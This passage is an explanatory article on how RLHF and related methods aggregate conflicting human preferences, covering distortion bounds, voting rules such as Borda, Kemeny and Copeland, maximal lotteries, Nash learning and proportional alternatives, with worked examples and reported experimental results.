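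Sharper choices make the guarantee worse because hesitation carries information about how strongly people feel. At β = 10, suppose that 4.8% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Choices between any two responses then split evenly, because the minority already pick their favourite almost every time and caring more would barely change that. Their favourite has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other response, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the floor remains even if the learner uses earlier answers to choose each pair.

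These figures describe training with no penalty for departing from the original model. Gölz and colleagues found that with a limit on how far the model may move, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their example has three responses, a, b and c. Suppose β is 10 and 99.9% of people value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while the remaining 0.1% value only b, at 1. On average, a is worth about 100 times as much as b. Both nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because its few supporters choose it almost every time. If c appears 2,000 times as often as a or b in the comparison data, the reward model's scores depend mostly on comparisons with c, so b scores above a. Suppose also that the original model splits its output between a and b and has effectively no chance of producing c. Training can then only shift probability between a and b, so it moves probability from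 a to b.

Thousands of near-copies of c in the candidate list would have the same effect. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

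*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model produces. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, so the reply refines the earlier result rather than disputing it. The analysis covers a version of RLHF that clips rewards, limiting how large they can get. In what Oko and colleagues call a representative regime, distortion grows like βB, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the original model. With no mismatch, a case Gölz and colleagues had left open, distortion is of order β, within a constant factor of the floor.

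The three-response example supports this diagnosis because it depends on an extreme mismatch. If the original model produced c even once in a billion samples, the limit that Gölz and colleagues use would let training raise c to as much as 4% of outputs. Almost everyone values c at 1, so that alone would bring the average utility to about 0.04, far above the 0.001 that b provides. Developers who collect comparisons on their own model's outputs are close to the favourable case, but those who reuse comparisons of other models' responses may not be.

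*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* shows that the exponential result is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, but the "decent" in its subtitle is a modest standard. According to its lay summary, RLHF without a mismatch can be "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". A distortion of order β supports this only when β is small. At β = 10, a bound of β would still allow a method to deliver only a tenth of the achievable utility.

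A particular group can also be badly served even when average utility is high. If half the users value only one response and half value only the other, any single distribution over the two gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that does this when the system knows which groups a user belongs to. It matches the floor for every group at once, even when groups overlap.

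They also measured distortion directly, using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, a training method based on maximal lotteries, and 1.08 under their own method. Both losses are small, but choosing among four coffees is an easy case. For language-model responses, Brodkey and colleagues tested six answers to a single question, which a language model rated.

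## Ways to choose the aggregation rule openly

Developers can choose the aggregation rule themselves by changing the judgments they collect, the reward model's output, the loss, or what they train the language model to do. Several of these proposals need more data than standard RLHF, and each lacks some property that another has.

### An explicit vote before or after reward fitting

Conitzer and colleagues suggest two places for a vote. In one design, a jury of annotators ranks the same responses to a prompt. The developers combine those rankings into one using a voting rule they have announced, then fit the reward model to the collective ranking in the usual way. The fit is still a Borda count, but it preserves the collective ranking because Borda count applied to a single ranking returns that ranking. If the 23 voters were the jury and the rule were ranked pairs, an unrestricted reward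 model would score the responses in the order B, C, A.

A jury needs several rankings of each set of responses, while the standard procedure uses one. If every ranking costs the same and the budget is fixed, a jury of seven can rank responses to only a seventh as many prompts, so the reward model has fewer examples to generalise from.

The other design aggregates preferences after the reward model is trained. The model takes a description of the annotator along with the prompt and the response, and predicts how that person would rate the response. Developers then draw a large sample of descriptions that represents everyone the system will affect, predict a rating for each, and combine the ratings with a stated welfare function such as the mean or the median. Annotators don't need to judge the same prompts, but developers must record characteristics of each annotator that predict their preferences,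 and know how common those characteristics are in the wider population.

For the college applicants, one such fact is family income. If the model predicted the students' ratings correctly, the mean would be 1.2 in favour of including the grant information, while the median would be −1, in favour of leaving it out. Anyone could see and dispute the choice between them. The sample can also correct for unrepresentative annotators. If low-income students were 40% of users but only 20% of annotators, a representative sample would raise the mean to 3.4.

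Predicted ratings reflect strength of feeling only if the feedback does. Conitzer and colleagues propose letting annotators choose among formats, including numerical ratings and free text, and having a language model translate everything into ratings. Halpern and colleagues describe an easier option, which is to collect a second comparison from each annotator. With one comparison each, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two related comparisons distinguish them, because in the split population each person's answers are correlated. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, this is enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population and so to maximise any welfare function. The time an annotator takes to answer also gives some information about strength of feeling.

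Developers could use the same predictions to pick a winning response directly. They could then train the language model to imitate the winning responses, or skip this training and hold a simulated election whenever a user sends a prompt. The second option would make the rule easy to change, but an election with 100 simulated voters and 16 candidate responses requires 1,600 predicted ratings per prompt. Conitzer and colleagues sketch these designs without testing them.

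### A range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning needs no new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and sets the probability that a beats b to

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version spreads each response's probability over a row of evenly spaced utility levels. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, and the developer decides afterwards how to reduce the range to one score. That decision is the aggregation rule.

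In full, their 2023 test on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data gave these results:

| Reward model | Jailbreak prompts where it scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
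| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions did worse than the standard pooled model on jailbreaks when responses were ranked by mean predicted score, so predicting a range didn't help by itself. When responses were ranked by the bottom 1% of predicted scores, the categorical version had roughly half as many jailbreak failures as the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower.

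A developer could also use the range to detect that a dataset mixes criteria, even if nobody recorded which criterion applied to which label. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in utility the responses themselves explain. In the mean-and-deviation version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

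The experiment shows what pooling two conflicting criteria can do to a reward model. It doesn't test the Borda theorem, because nobody calculated the responses' Borda scores to compare with the rewards. It also provides little evidence about people with different values, because the hidden context was the labelling instruction.

The range also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, because the categorical loss depends only on which of two utility levels is higher, and the spacing between levels doesn't affect the fit. If the disagreement is between people, ranking by the bottom 1% nearly lets one annotator in a hundred veto a response.

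### A different loss

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the comparisons and the single score but replace the Bradley-Terry loss. The standard loss goes on growing as the model becomes more confident about a comparison it gets wrong. One of their replacements is

σ(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ),

where τ is a smoothing constant. This loss is close to 0 when the scores put the pair in the right order and never exceeds 1 when they don't. As τ shrinks, the average loss approaches the share of comparisons that the scores get wrong.

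The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments. The 23 voters make three judgments each, 69 in total. The ranking B, C, A contradicts 30 of them, compared with 33 for the Borda ranking C, B, A and 36 for A, B, C. Kemeny therefore chooses B, C, A, as ranked pairs did.

An and colleagues prove that as τ goes to zero, the best-fitting scores approach a Kemeny ranking, or the closest to one that the reward model can express, provided that no scores tie in the limit. They don't claim that training will find those scores. That may be difficult because when τ is small, the loss is almost flat except near ties, so it gives little guidance about which scores to change.

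They also propose a loss meant to follow the Copeland rule, but the proofs for it establish much less. One shows that for a single pair considered alone, the best score gap favours the majority's choice, which is also true of Bradley-Terry. Another shows that a smoothed count of each response's wins approaches a Copeland count, but these are wins under the learned scores, and the top response in any strict ranking scores higher than all the others. Neither result connects the learned ranking to the majorities in the population. When the loss's penalty on large gaps is negligible, making the loss sharper turns its average into the same count of disagreements as the Kemeny loss, apart from constants.

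The evidence that this loss recovers the population's Copeland winner comes from synthetic tests with 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, each with its own freely adjustable score. The loss found the winner reliably when majorities were stable and less reliably near ties. Kemeny and Copeland both rank a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, so success in those cases doesn't show which of the two rules the loss follows.

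Under Bradley-Terry, the gap between two responses' rewards grows with the size of the majority that prefers one to the other. Both losses discard this information. A sharp Kemeny loss depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning still responds to the sizes of the gaps.

### Rules for restricted reward models

Ge and colleagues show that when Kemeny is limited to the rankings that a linear reward model can express, it can reverse a unanimous preference, just as the Bradley-Terry fit can. Their proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, requires the ranking to respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the response with the most wins (the highest Copeland count) among those that some linear reward can put first while meeting this requirement. It then fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed.

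In the six-response example where the Bradley-Terry fit scored the copy of c below c, two thirds of the annotators share one ranking, which a linear reward can produce. The rule returns that ranking, which places the copy of c above c.

Ge and colleagues prove three more properties. The rule agrees with the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so, it puts first any response that most annotators rank first, and the winner still wins if an annotator moves it up their ranking. However, the rule can give two groups of annotators the same ranking and then produce a different one when the groups are merged. It doesn't require complete rankings, but it does require knowing which response the majority prefers in every pair and whether that preference is unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this by sampling. Unanimity is hard to estimate reliably because one careless label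 removes the constraint.

The guarantees also assume that a linear reward could have produced each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the rule returns nothing if no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no linear reward can put the middle one first, even if every annotator does. Their solution adds a separate correction to each response's linear score. They drop enough majority preferences to break any cycles, then look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the remaining majority preferences and the unanimous ones. In the example, if the feature has a weight of 1, a correction of 1.001 raises the middle response's score to 2.001, just above the third response's score of 2.

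The corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a working reward model would have to use the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong. They tested it on data from a deliberation study where groups of five ranked four statements written by a language model. Using 500 questions at a time, they found that the linear part reversed 1.39% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

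For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.44% and 2.24%. The 2.24% is a first indication of how often a linear Bradley-Terry model overturns unanimity in real data, though five people are far more likely to agree than a whole population. All these percentages cover only the pairs used to fit the models, so they don't show how well either model ranks new responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the Bradley-Terry loss and change the comparisons. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives each comparison a direction and a length. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference if all directions are equally common and all lengths are equal. This holds even for pairs that nobody compared. The reward can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. Real comparisons are unlikely to be spread this evenly, so developers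 would have to select or reweight them.

### Targets other than the top score

When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking must go against at least one majority. A maximal lottery avoids this because it assigns probabilities instead of ranking the responses, chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. For the 23 voters, it gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B gets the largest share because C beats A by 7 votes, and C gets the smallest because A beats B by only 1. Against this lottery, A, B and C each win exactly half the time.

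Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery. It uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. This model can represent cycles, unlike a reward model that gives each response a single score. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the preference model favours over its current outputs. If it starts by producing A, B and C equally often, C has the highest win rate against that mixture and becomes more common. B beats C, so B gains next, and then A gains because it beats B. At equilibrium, no other mixture would win more than half the time against the current one.

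In practice, developers using Nash learning add a penalty for departing from the original model, as in RLHF. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives the solution, which has the same form as RLHF's but replaces a response's fitted reward with its win rate against the trained model's output. Borda count averages over whatever opponents the developers sampled, whereas Nash learning uses the trained model's output as the opponents. Without the penalty, the result is the maximal lottery.

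A maximal lottery avoids some of Borda count's problems. It always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, exact copies don't affect it, and it has the lowest possible distortion. But it can lower a response's probability of being chosen when that response gains support. Suppose one of the two voters who rank C > B > A switches to C > A > B. A then beats B by 3 votes instead of 1, which raises C's probability and lowers A's from 27% to 23%.

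*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses with almost equal support. Without a penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always produce the one with slightly more support, so a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result.

Kim and colleagues want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. If only 8 of 23 voters prefer A to C, at most 8 can rank A first. The method finds each response's worst head-to-head result and makes its probability proportional to that number. For the 23 voters, the worst results are 8 votes for A, 11 for B and 10 for C:

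| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 34.8% | 39.1% | 26.1% |
| Proportional method | 27.6% | 37.9% | 34.5% |
| Maximal lottery | 27.3% | 63.6% | 9.1% |
| Nash learning, β = 10, equal starting probabilities | 21.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% |

In this example, every response is guaranteed at least 23/29 (79%) of its share of first choices, and A gets exactly that. The guarantee weakens when there are many strong responses. With M responses, no method that uses only comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M of each share for every population.

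A rule cannot both be proportional and always choose the Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, a Condorcet rule must choose it every time, while a proportional rule must sometimes choose the other. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves their method towards the response whose worst head-to-head result is best, which is the Condorcet winner if one exists.

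They measured the trade-off using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time and Nash learning's 77%, but each gave at least one group's favourite zero probability. The fully proportional method won only 60% of the time, but gave every favourite at least 49% of its share on average. They also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters and found the same trade-off when simulated people chose among ten colours. In a test on ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences of groups that wanted different levels of expertise. The worst-off group received 14% of its share, compared with 13% under DPO.

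Whether proportionality is desirable depends on why people disagree. If 10% of annotators overlook an arithmetic slip and prefer the wrong answer, the proportional method will give that answer 10% of the time. A majority rule is clearly better here. Proportionality makes more sense for matters of taste or contested values, but comparisons alone don't show why annotators disagree.

Developers can also use several reward models instead of looking for one distribution that suits everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe small sets of reward models whose combined choices match the observed shares. Developers can train a separate language model with each one, then show users several answers or let them pick the model closest to their views. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to individuals may narrow the information people see. Conitzer and colleagues add that a government may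 need a single system for all its citizens, and that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict.

### What developers disclose

Vojnović writes that in current alignment pipelines "Nobody writes down the rule" for combining competing preferences. This remark comes from an introduction and isn't based on a survey of developers, so it doesn't show that every developer leaves the rule unstated. When a developer reports using majority-vote labels, a reader who knows the theory can infer the Copeland rule, although Halpern and colleagues note that developers treat the vote margins these labels discard as noise.

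An outsider could work out the aggregation rule only if the developer published at least how it draws the responses for comparison, how many people label each pair, whether it takes a majority vote of their labels, and which loss it minimises.
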